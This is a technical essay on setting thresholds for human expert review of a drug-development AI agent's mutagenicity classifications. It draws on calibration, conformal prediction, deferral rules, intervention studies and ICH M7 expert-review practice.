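*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to medical questions, using a classifier trained to tell ordinary licensing-exam questions from specialist ones. The classifier distinguished the two kinds, but it rated all the specialist questions about equally unfamiliar, so it could not pick out the ones the model would get wrong. A company could still use such a classifier to send every molecule of an unfamiliar type to the toxicologist,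 which amounts to a fixed checkpoint for the whole type.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that comes with a guarantee. For the impurity agent it would work like this:

1. The company collects $n$ molecules whose true class it knows and which played no part in training the model.
2. For each molecule, it computes a score, $s_i = 1 - \hat{p}_i$, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability the model gave to the true class.
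3. It picks an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and sets $q$ to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 99 molecules, this is the 95th.
4. For a new impurity, the set includes every class whose probability is at least $1 - q$.

The agent's decision goes ahead if the set contains one class and goes to the toxicologist if it contains both classes or neither. The set will contain the true class at least 95 per cent of the time, however bad the model is, because a bad model produces more sets with both classes.

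The guarantee holds only on average, though. Among 1,000 impurities of which 100 are mutagenic, it allows 50 misses, and all 50 could be mutagenic impurities labelled harmless. The company can prevent this by setting a separate $q$ for each class, provided it has enough known mutagens. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test cases. A new synthesis route with unusual by-products breaks this assumption. An agent's trajectory also breaks it, because the agent's earlier decisions change the cases it handles later.

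### Missing knowledge and ambiguity

Low confidence can mean that the model lacks knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or that the task itself leaves the answer open, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The second kind includes random noise in measurements as well as ambiguous instructions. If $\theta$ ranges over the models that are plausible given the data, the total uncertainty about an answer $y$ to an input $x$ splits into two parts:

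$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average of each model's own uncertainty (aleatoric), and the second measures how much the models disagree (epistemic). Suppose two equally plausible models assess impurity 23. If both give it a 50 per cent chance of being mutagenic, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one is certain it is mutagenic and the other certain it isn't, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A trigger that uses only the total can't distinguish these cases.

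The split is hard to compute in practice because the formula needs a range of models and a company runs only one. With one model, the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from ignorance. Lin and colleagues describe several substitutes, such as training small variants of the model and comparing them.

The cause of an agent's uncertainty determines who can help. The toxicologist may know of test results for a close relative of impurity 23 that the agent missed. If nobody has tested anything similar, she is uncertain too, and the company needs an Ames test, the standard laboratory test for mutations in bacteria. The experts in *SciPredict* were in this position on the questions they answered correctly only 5 per cent of the time. If the daily dose is ambiguous, whoever designed the trial can tell the agent whether it is 100 or 200 milligrams, but the toxicologist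 may not know. If the laboratory's measurements are noisy, someone has to repeat them, because no expert can remove the noise by looking at them.

### From single steps to a whole trajectory

An agent can report a confidence at every step, but the company mainly wants to know whether the whole job will come out right. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration. Step-level calibration is the definition above, applied to each step's own goal. Trajectory-level calibration concerns an estimate $\hat{R}(h_t)$ of the chance that the whole task will succeed, given the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. The estimate is calibrated if, at every step number separately,

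$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r) = r$$

where $Y = 1$ now means that the task succeeded. "Separately" is important because otherwise too little confidence early on could cancel out too much later.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a task whose two steps must both succeed and both depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences and their product stay the same, but the task never succeeds.

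What the product leaves out is the correlation between the steps. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Here $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of a step's outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose the impurity agent's classifications and limits are each right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time. If a wrong classification always causes a wrong limit and nothing else does, the correlation between the errors, $\rho$, is 1 and both are right 90 per cent of the time.

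The correlation depends on what counts as a correct step. The agent chose the correct limit for the class it had assigned to impurity 23, so stage three succeeded by its local goal but failed if judged by whether the limit protects participants. The multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is untrue of agents that notice a mistake and try again.

In a simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that steps tend to succeed or fail together. Over 20 steps, multiplying the success rates gave 49.0 per cent, but 62.2 per cent of runs had no wrong step. This correlation makes the product too low, so it can't explain why some agents greatly overestimate their chances of success. In another test, with chains of four unrelated questions, overconfidence at individual steps affected the estimate about ten times as much as the correlation did.

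### Stated confidence over up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues also had agents state, after every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered the same 300 questions by searching a set of documents, with a limit of six steps. Two smaller models did the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with a limit of 50 steps. Lin and colleagues compared the stated probabilities with a simple baseline that predicts success from the step number alone.

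| Model and task | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.562 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 0.248 | above baseline | 0.495 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.755 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

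The gaps are the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

On the household tasks, the step number predicted success much better than the agent's own forecast did, because runs that are going well finish early. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time. Llama's forecast tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On the questions, the step number was a poor predictor because most runs were about the same length. Gemini's forecast ranked runs better than the baseline did, but its probabilities were far too high. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were too small to support a conclusion.

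All four became more overconfident towards the end, which an average over all steps can hide. Qwen2.5-32B's forecast was 16.6 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating on all the steps together cut its calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A company that checked only the overall error would miss that the forecast was still much too high near the end, when the impurity agent would be approving a batch or drafting a submission.

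None of these tasks is much like drug development, and the 50-step runs used small models. Gemini's gap in the late steps is based on only 13 measurements. Still, the same drift appeared in every run, so it makes sense to check an agent's late steps separately.

Token-based signals have a different limitation. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, computed 14 of them at every step of 1,864 runs. They then restarted the runs from each step with several kinds of help, about 82,000 times in all. On their main benchmark, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the signals together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the signals that best identified failing runs were not the best at finding the step where help improved the result. A high risk of failure is therefore different from a large benefit from stepping in, which Lin and colleagues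 call intervention advantage.

### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong output whose uncertainty signal stays on the safe side of the threshold, so no uncertainty trigger sends it to an expert. If the agent wrongly calls impurity 23 harmless with a confidence of 0.99, repeats that answer in all ten samples, and a second model gives the same answer, the error sets off none of the triggers described above. Mutagenicity software can also produce confident false negatives.

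In Lin and colleagues' runs on household tasks, the first wrong step came early, about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in their action. Fewer than one in ten of the runs with a wrong step succeeded. In about six in ten, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but by then it had used up too many of its steps to finish the task.

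In biomedicine, relying on a model's stated confidence seems riskiest on specialist questions. She and colleagues tested five large models from 2026 on licensing-exam and specialist questions, using AUROC to measure how well each model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (0.5 is chance). Qwen3.7-Plus got 94.5 per cent of the exam questions right, with an AUROC of 0.869. On the specialist questions, it got 57.5 per cent right and its AUROC fell to 0.614. The other four models got 30.5 to 45 per cent of the specialist questions right, with AUROCs between 0.408 and 0.538, so their confidence was almost no help in finding the errors.

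She and her colleagues call a high AUROC good calibration, but AUROC measures how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Their most detailed results come from an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, which got only 14.8 per cent of the specialist questions right, when guessing would get about 10 per cent. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no signal could pick out. Lucky guesses don't explain the results for the larger models, which did far better than chance and still mostly couldn't rank their answers. The older model's repeated samples often agreed on a wrong answer, so asking it again would not have exposed the error.

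In *SciPredict*, an AI grader found false certainty, meaning high confidence in the prediction, in an average of 43.6 per cent of wrong answers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) shows how much calibration depends on the task. GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of only 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about mechanisms, but all the models were overconfident when judging whether a scientific advance was feasible, with errors between 0.16 and 0.31.

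Models have become better at declining to answer when they don't know a fact. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses wrongly in such cases. The lowest reported rate was 28 per cent in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025) and 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon, by late 2026, although a model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often. This improvement probably helps most when an agent lacks a fact and can recognize that it does. Impurity 23 is a harder case, because the agent has a structure, a prediction and published data, and draws the wrong conclusion from them.

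To measure its rate of confident errors, a company has to check a random sample of the outputs that its trigger let through, because the cases sent for review are the ones where the agent was unsure. If 59 thorough checks turned up no errors, that would put the rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, as with the test of a model under Annex 22. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, the toxicologist would have to check 299 outputs without finding an error.

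## Setting the threshold for expert review

A calibrated confidence score estimates the chance that an output is wrong, but it does not determine what chance of error is acceptable. A 3 per cent chance may be fine for the layout of a table and far too high for a mutagenicity classification. The acceptable level depends on how much harm an error would do, how much time and money a review takes, and how much the reviewer improves the answer.

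### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could either name a class or abstain. A correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs $\lambda$. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, naming it is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}$, so that is its expected cost. Naming any other class costs at least as much. The system should therefore decide when $1 - p_{\max} \le \lambda$, which is the same as

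$$p_{\max} \ge 1 - \lambda$$

and abstain otherwise. With two classes, $p_{\max}$ is never below one half, so a system with $\lambda$ above one half would never abstain.

$\lambda$ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 200 dollars and an error costs 100,000, $\lambda$ is 0.002 and the threshold, $1 - \lambda$, is 0.998. Acharya's threshold of 95 per cent therefore implies that an error costs only 20 times as much as a review. That may be about right for the promotional material he had in mind, but it would be hard to defend for impurities in tablets.

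Chow's rule only requires probabilities calibrated well enough to put each case on the right side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $\lambda$ at 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, because both are above 0.8. This is still hard to achieve when the threshold is near 0.998, since a company would need about 1,500 checked outputs with no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent.

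If the impurity agent calls a mutagenic impurity harmless, trial participants are exposed to it, which is much worse than the unnecessary purification that results from calling a harmless one mutagenic. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version of the rule, in which the system abstains when every answer has a higher expected cost than abstaining. Suppose the first error costs 100,000 dollars, the second 5,000 and a review 200. The agent should then answer "harmless" only if the probability that the impurity is mutagenic is below 0.2 per cent, answer "mutagenic" only if it is above 96 per cent, and send everything in between to the toxicologist.

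All this assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the impurity agent, one kind of error is worse than the other, which is already a reason to use two thresholds.

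### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention, as if the toxicologist's answer were equally good on every impurity. Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, put the expert's own errors into the calculation. As Lin and colleagues set it out, the system learns both an answer $h(x)$ and a deferral rule $r(x)$, which is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it doesn't, by minimizing

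$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1 - r(x))\,\ell(h(x), y) + r(x)\big(\ell(m(x), y) + c_{\text{ask}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $m(x)$ is the expert's answer, $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong answer and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking. A case should go to the expert only if the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus $c_{\text{ask}}$.

Suppose the agent has called two impurities harmless, and a wrong answer of that kind again costs 100,000 dollars.

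| Impurity | Agent wrong | Toxicologist wrong | Agent's expected loss | Toxicologist's expected loss plus 200 for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 2% | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 31 | 40% | 40% | 40,000 | 40,200 |

Chow's rule would send her both, with impurity 31 as the more urgent. But impurity 31's structure is unlike any that has been tested, so she would be guessing too, and deferring the case to her would cost 200 dollars for no gain. Instead of the "harmless" label, the case needs a cautious default or an experiment, neither of which requires her opinion on the structure. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the impurity is mutagenic, applying the stricter limit has an expected cost of only 3,000 dollars (a 60 per cent chance of wasting 5,000), and an Ames test might settle the question.

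Such a rule is hard to learn because a computer can't easily minimize the formula directly, so developers train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag showed that common substitutes based on confidence can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. They fixed this by treating "defer" as one more class that the model can choose.

The training data are probably the bigger obstacle in drug development. The method needs cases where the true answer is known and the expert answered independently. If a company has only ever asked its toxicologist to review the agent's classifications, it has records only of how often she agreed with them.

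### When a sign-off is worth its cost

An expert who must sign off on an agent's output can correct a wrong output or spoil a correct one, so it matters how often she does each. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is wrong. Her detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong outputs that she catches and corrects, and her false override rate $f$ is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes or rejects. An escaped error, meaning one that gets past her and is acted on, costs $L$. A wrong override costs $M$, and the review costs $c$.

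Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is

$$p(1-d)L + (1-p)fM + c$$

The review pays when this is less than $pL$, which simplifies to

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,f\,M + c$$

The left side is the expected saving from the errors she catches. The right side is the expected damage from her own mistakes plus the cost of her time. Solving for $p$ gives the error probability above which a review is worthwhile:

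$$p^* = \frac{fM + c}{dL + fM}$$

With a false override rate of 2 per cent, this gives the following thresholds.

| Escaped error ($L$) | Wrong override ($M$) | Review ($c$) | Detection rate ($d$) | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.05% |
| Same as $M$ | Same as $L$ | 0 | 0.6 | 3.2% |

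The first two rows differ only in the reviewer. The weaker reviewer's threshold is three times as high, so fewer cases are worth sending to her, even if a company wants to make up for her weakness by sending more. In the extreme case, a toxicologist who signs a table she can't check has a $d$ and an $f$ of zero, so her review isn't worth doing at any $p$.

In the last row, review is free and all mistakes cost the same. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors still makes the results worse if the error probability is below 3.2 per cent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. She corrects 6 of them but spoils about 20 of the 990 that were right, leaving 24 wrong outputs. If the company considers the consequences of errors instead of their number, the same review can still be worth it. With the costs in the first row, it replaces six errors at 100,000 dollars each with twenty at 5,000, so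 the total falls from 1,000,000 dollars to about 700,000, including the cost of the reviews.

These costs describe outputs that say "harmless". If the agent says "mutagenic", they trade places, because the agent's error now wastes 5,000 dollars and the toxicologist's wrong override puts a mutagen in the tablets. With the same $d$ and $f$, the threshold is then

$$p^* = \frac{0.02 \times 100{,}000 + 200}{0.6 \times 5{,}000 + 0.02 \times 100{,}000} = 0.44$$

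A single reviewer should review the agent's "mutagenic" classifications only if they are almost as likely to be wrong as right. A rule that sends her every uncertain classification, whether "mutagenic" or "non-mutagenic", would give her many chances to relax a correct limit.

The formula can also compare two kinds of review. Suppose a quick look costs 200 dollars and catches 60 per cent of errors, while a full reassessment costs 2,000 dollars and catches 90 per cent. The reassessment catches an extra 30 per cent of errors for an extra 1,800 dollars, so it is worthwhile only when $p \times 0.3 \times 100{,}000$ exceeds 1,800, that is, when $p$ is above 6 per cent. The company would let "harmless" calls through when $p$ is below 0.5 per cent, have the expert take a quick look between 0.5 and 6 per cent, and ask for a full reassessment above that.

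In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derived the special case with equal losses and free reviews, then tested it on agents. Their reviewer was a small language model, called a critic, that predicted whether another agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or sent it a warning. The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. But on one set of questions, the interventions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 per cent to at most 38.5 per cent. The agent seldom recovered after a correct warning and often went wrong after an unnecessary one.

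They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without intervention, to estimate the rates before deployment. In the pilot for one agent doing household tasks, the failure rate was 89 per cent, the recovery rate (their equivalent of $d$) was 12 per cent and the disruption rate (their $f$) was 56 per cent. At those recovery and disruption rates, intervention should help only if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time, which it did. In the full test, its success rate rose from 5.8 to as much as 8.6 per cent. The pilot had little data on disruption, since an intervention can disrupt only tasks that would otherwise succeed, and on average only about five of the 50 did. A company with a good impurity agent would have the opposite problem, because 50 classifications might include only one or two errors, far too few to estimate the toxicologist's detection rate.

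### Choosing the threshold from past results

Companies may be unwilling to put a price on harm to trial participants, or unable to compare it with an hour of a toxicologist's time. Franc and colleagues describe two approaches that don't require either. A company can set the highest error rate it will accept among outputs that skip review, then let through as many as possible. Or it can fix the share of outputs that skip review and minimize their error rate. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a single threshold on the expected loss of each case, with a random choice between cases exactly at the threshold where necessary. The three approaches differ only in how they set the threshold.

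The usual tool for setting the threshold is a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of outputs that go ahead without expert review, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs (or their average loss, if some errors are worse than others). Suppose the company has established the true class of 1,000 impurities that the agent called harmless, and 60 of the calls were wrong. The company sorts the calls by confidence and calculates the coverage and selective risk that each threshold would have produced.

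| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Sent to the toxicologist | Errors let through | Selective risk | Error rate among outputs newly let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 400 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 200 | 11 | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 100 | 19 | 2.1% | 8% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 60 | 6.0% | 41% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good confidence score, the curve stays low until coverage is nearly complete. Researchers often summarize it by the area underneath, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the average selective risk if someone picked the coverage at random. The area is useful for comparing confidence scores, but companies don't pick their coverage at random, so the part of the curve near a company's own threshold is more informative.

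The sign-off condition applies to outputs near the confidence threshold, not to selective risk, which is the average error rate of all outputs above it. Suppose the toxicologist's detection rate is 0.2, so that a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 1.5 per cent. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the selective risk is only 1.4 per cent, because the average includes 600 very safe outputs. But of the 200 outputs with confidence between 0.95 and 0.99, 4.5 per cent are wrong, which is three times the rate at which review becomes worthwhile.

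The curve also leaves out the errors that the toxicologist misses. At 0.95, the company sends her 200 outputs, of which 49 are wrong. If she catches 60 per cent of those errors, she misses about 20, which is more than the 11 that never reached her. Roughly 31 of the 60 errors remain, but the curve includes only the 11.

**Conformal risk control** adds a statistical guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in 2024 as an extension of conformal prediction. In this application, the company counts a loss of 1 whenever a wrong output skips review, so the loss can only fall as the threshold rises. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

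$$\frac{\text{errors let through} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of checked outputs and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share of outputs that are both wrong and unreviewed. For an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, a threshold of 0.95 fails, because 12/1,001 is 1.2 per cent. A threshold of 0.99 passes with 0.3 per cent, and a finer search would find a value in between. The guarantee is an average over all outputs, including those she reviews, so it doesn't cap the selective risk. It also requires new impurities to come from the same source as the checked ones.

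Farzaneh and Simeone use a related method, Learn-Then-Test, to set the threshold at which a small model passes an action to a larger one. The method keeps only the candidate thresholds that pass statistical tests for two requirements, a minimum success rate and a maximum share of steps passed on. In their experiments, the chosen threshold meets both with a probability of at least 90 per cent, if the test runs resemble later use. If no candidate passes, the system runs the small model alone. They call this default conservative because it never exceeds the limit on calls to the larger model. The same default would be unsafe for the impurity agent because the toxicologist would review none of its outputs. A company that borrowed the method should instead send every output to the toxicologist when no threshold passes.

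Limited reviewer hours often determine the threshold. If the toxicologist has time for only 200 reviews per 1,000 outputs, the threshold is 0.95 whatever the costs. The company can still use the table to estimate what this limit costs. With a detection rate of 0.6 and the original prices, each additional review in the next band would save about 2,400 dollars on average, after paying for her time. The company can use this figure to decide whether to hire a second toxicologist, but it won't have the figure if it only adjusts the threshold each month to fit her schedule.

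**Recalibration** is necessary whenever something changes the relation between the score and the errors. A new model version does this, as Sánchez's chart-reading results suggested, and so can new prediction software or an unfamiliar kind of chemistry. To correct their critic's overconfidence, Vasudev and colleagues divided its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The constant was 1.05 when the critic watched MiniMax-M2.1 and 8.81 when it watched GLM-4.7, so the same raw score could give very different probabilities for the two agents. The company should therefore treat a threshold as valid only for the agent version it was set for, and check a fresh sample before letting a new version skip any reviews. A new reviewer also moves the threshold by changing $d$ and $f$, though companies are less likely to think of that.

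### A threshold at every step

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) applies a threshold during an agent's run. A small, cheap model reasons about each step and proposes an action. If the action's perplexity is above the threshold, a larger model reasons about the step from scratch, and the agent carries out the larger model's action instead. No person reviews either model's actions.

They first tested whether the perplexity of the action or of the reasoning was better at separating right steps from wrong ones. In 100 practice runs on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.2 judged 856 of 2,411 steps to be wrong. The perplexity of the action did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.62 for the reasoning. They then set the threshold at the value that would have led to an average of five calls to the larger model per run. This is the same method as setting a threshold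 by available reviewer hours, except that the limit is computing cost.

In the main test of 400 runs, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time alone and 80.8 per cent with deferral to GPT-5.2, which succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time alone. The agent deferred about 15 per cent of its steps, and the whole test cost 16 dollars instead of 45. On a second task, finding a key and opening a door, deferral raised success from 85.5 to 95 per cent, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99 per cent.

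Deferring at random steps with the same budget reached 77.0 per cent on the household tasks, so most of the improvement came from having a stronger model take some of the steps. Choosing the steps by uncertainty added about four points. The deferrals also came late in the runs. The small model became more uncertain as a run went wrong, so it often deferred when the run was already going badly.

Interruptions matter more when the agent defers to a human expert instead of a larger model. A larger model can handle five interruptions per task, but an agent that took 200 steps to control impurities and deferred 15 per cent of them would interrupt the toxicologist 30 times. She may also simply accept the agent's answer, because she starts from it at sign-off, whereas the larger model always works out its own action.

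Piatrashyn and colleagues note another difficulty, which would also arise with human experts. They set the threshold using runs in which the small model acted alone. Once deferral is on, the larger model's actions lead to different situations, which changes the distribution of the small model's uncertainty. The number of calls in their tests was only slightly off target, and they suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with deferral on. For the impurity agent, that would mean setting the threshold on runs in which the toxicologist was already correcting its classifications.

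### Equal risk, unequal benefit

A more basic objection is that a threshold on risk answers the wrong question. It measures how likely the agent is to fail if it continues, when the decision depends on how much better things would go if someone intervened. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention $i$ in a situation $h$ as

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

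where $Q$ is the expected value of the final result, after costs. This is the intervention advantage. Two situations can have the same 82 per cent risk of failure, but in one a stronger agent could still rescue the task and in the other nobody could. Handing over is right in the first, and in the second it is better to give up. No threshold on risk can treat them differently, and recalibration doesn't help, because it gives equal scores equal values.

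To measure how much this matters, they replayed runs up to a chosen point and tried each option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. In these first tests, the "expert" was a program that knew how to do the task. On ALFWorld, among situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent and quitting was best in 48 per cent, with the two groups mixed together along the risk scale. They then trained two versions of the same predictor on the same inputs, one to predict whether the agent would fail and the other to predict how well things would turn out after a handover. The average shortfall from the best option was 0.513 for the first and 0.094 for the second, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1. Cutting the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 left its shortfall unchanged.

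The advantage held up when a real helper, GPT-5.4, took over in 300 new tasks. A trigger based on failure risk handed over 48 per cent of the runs, and the agent succeeded in 37 per cent. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35 per cent and succeeded in 45 per cent. Handing over every run led to success in 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit. On their scale, the better controller did only slightly better than quitting every task immediately, so these were hard conditions for any oversight. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, the improvement was small, and on one set it could have been due to chance.

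Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their restarted runs. Help given at a random step lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded, by up to 0.32 out of 1 for one agent. They therefore trained a monitor on the measured effect of help at each step and set its threshold to disturb only 5 to 30 per cent of successful runs. The monitor improved on the unassisted agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Allowing it to intervene in every run reduced the gain in nine of the 12. ReDAct's perplexity trigger gained 0.3 and 0.5 points for the two agents on their main benchmark, using completed runs, while the trained monitor gained 4.4 and 1.0.

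The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out simple thresholds. For a sign-off, the intervention advantage is the saving from the earlier condition:

$$\tau = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,M - c = p\,(dL + fM) - (fM + c)$$

If the detection rate, the false override rate and the costs are the same for every case, the advantage of review rises linearly with $p$. A threshold at $p^*$ then selects exactly the cases where review is worthwhile, so no more elaborate rule can do better. A threshold is also optimal under Chow's rule, because the cost of abstaining is fixed. More generally, a threshold is optimal if the advantage changes from negative to positive only once as the risk rises. It fails when something other than $p$ varies enough to break that pattern, such as the toxicologist's knowledge of a chemical family or the damage that an error can still do at that point in the workflow.

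When errors are very expensive, even large differences in $d$ may not change whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose the agent's "harmless" label has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong for one impurity, and the toxicologist would catch the error 5 per cent of the time. With the original costs, her review still saves 1,740 dollars on average. For another impurity, the chance of error is 10 per cent, but she would catch it 60 per cent of the time, so her review saves 5,710 dollars on average. Both reviews are worth doing if she has time. If she has time for only one, the second saves more, even though ranking the impurities by chance of error would put the first ahead.

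A company could have its toxicologist classify a random sample of impurities before she sees the agent's answers, then use laboratory tests to find out who was right. It can't replay her decisions as Zhang and colleagues replayed their agents, because she would remember the impurities. Even with a rough split of the results, for example between chemical families she knows well and ones that nobody has tested, the company would learn where her limited hours are most useful and which uncertain cases should go straight to the laboratory.

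## Expert review of uncertain toxicity predictions since 2014

Toxicologists have been resolving uncertain computer predictions under the ICH M7 guideline for more than a decade, so there is some evidence on how well this kind of review works. ICH, the body through which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical rules, adopted M7 in June 2014. According to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (2020), M7 was the first international guideline to accept such predictions in place of a biological test for an effect on human health. Drug impurities are well suited to prediction because they are numerous, occur in traces and are sometimes unstable, so a laboratory often can't isolate enough of one to test it.

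Under the current version of ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a company without test data needs predictions from two kinds of program. A rule-based program looks for structural alerts, which are fragments of a molecule that toxicologists have linked to mutations. A statistical program learns from past test results which structures are linked to mutations. One program is not enough because each misses many mutagens. *A practical application of two in silico systems* (Greene, Dobo and colleagues, 2015) compared popular programs on 801 chemicals and found that they caught between 48 and 68 per cent of the mutagens.

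If neither program finds an alert, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing. An expert can review any result "if warranted", including a conflict between the two programs, but the guideline gives no procedure for this review. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) is stricter. If one program reports that the molecule is out of domain, the company must do more work before it treats the impurity as non-mutagenic. An expert also can't clear an impurity just by looking at its structure and seeing no alert.

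### The Ames test and the five classes

Both programs predict the result of an Ames test, which uses strains of bacteria with a mutation that stops them from making an amino acid they need. The laboratory exposes the bacteria to the chemical and puts them on plates with too little of that amino acid for them to multiply. Only bacteria that mutate back can form colonies, so the chemical is mutagenic if the number of colonies clearly rises with the dose. Some chemicals become mutagenic only after the body processes them, so the laboratory repeats the test with enzymes from rat liver.

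The programs, the test and any published data together put each impurity into one of five classes.

| Class | Evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known to be mutagenic and to cause cancer | Applies a limit specific to the compound |
| 2 | Known to be mutagenic, no cancer data | Applies the default limit for mutagens |
| 3 | Alert unrelated to the drug's own structure, no mutagenicity data | Applies the default limit or runs an Ames test |
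| 4 | Alert shared with the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Treats it as an ordinary impurity |
| 5 | No alert, or enough data to show that the alert is a false alarm | Treats it as an ordinary impurity |

The expert usually has to choose between class 3 and class 5, the choice that the agent got wrong for impurity 23.

### One review, step by step

Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, describe several reviews in enough detail to follow. They work at Lhasa Limited, which makes the rule-based program Derek Nexus and the statistical program Sarah Nexus. One of their compounds went through these steps:

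1. Derek found an alert for an aromatic amine or amide. Sarah predicted a negative result with a confidence of 40 per cent, a level at which it is right about 70 per cent of the time. By default, the conflict counted as a positive.
2. The reviewers read the notes attached to the alert. Amides of this kind do their damage after enzymes turn them into an amine and then into a form that attacks DNA. Groups that pull electrons out of the ring can prevent this, and the compound had a bromine atom in a position where it might do so.
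3. They ran the expected amine through Sarah, which predicted a negative result with a confidence of 31 per cent.
4. They looked for tested relatives. One had the amine's bromine in the same position and another had its acid group in the same position. Both had tested negative in several strains of bacteria.
5. They overruled Derek and chose class 5. The Ames test was negative.

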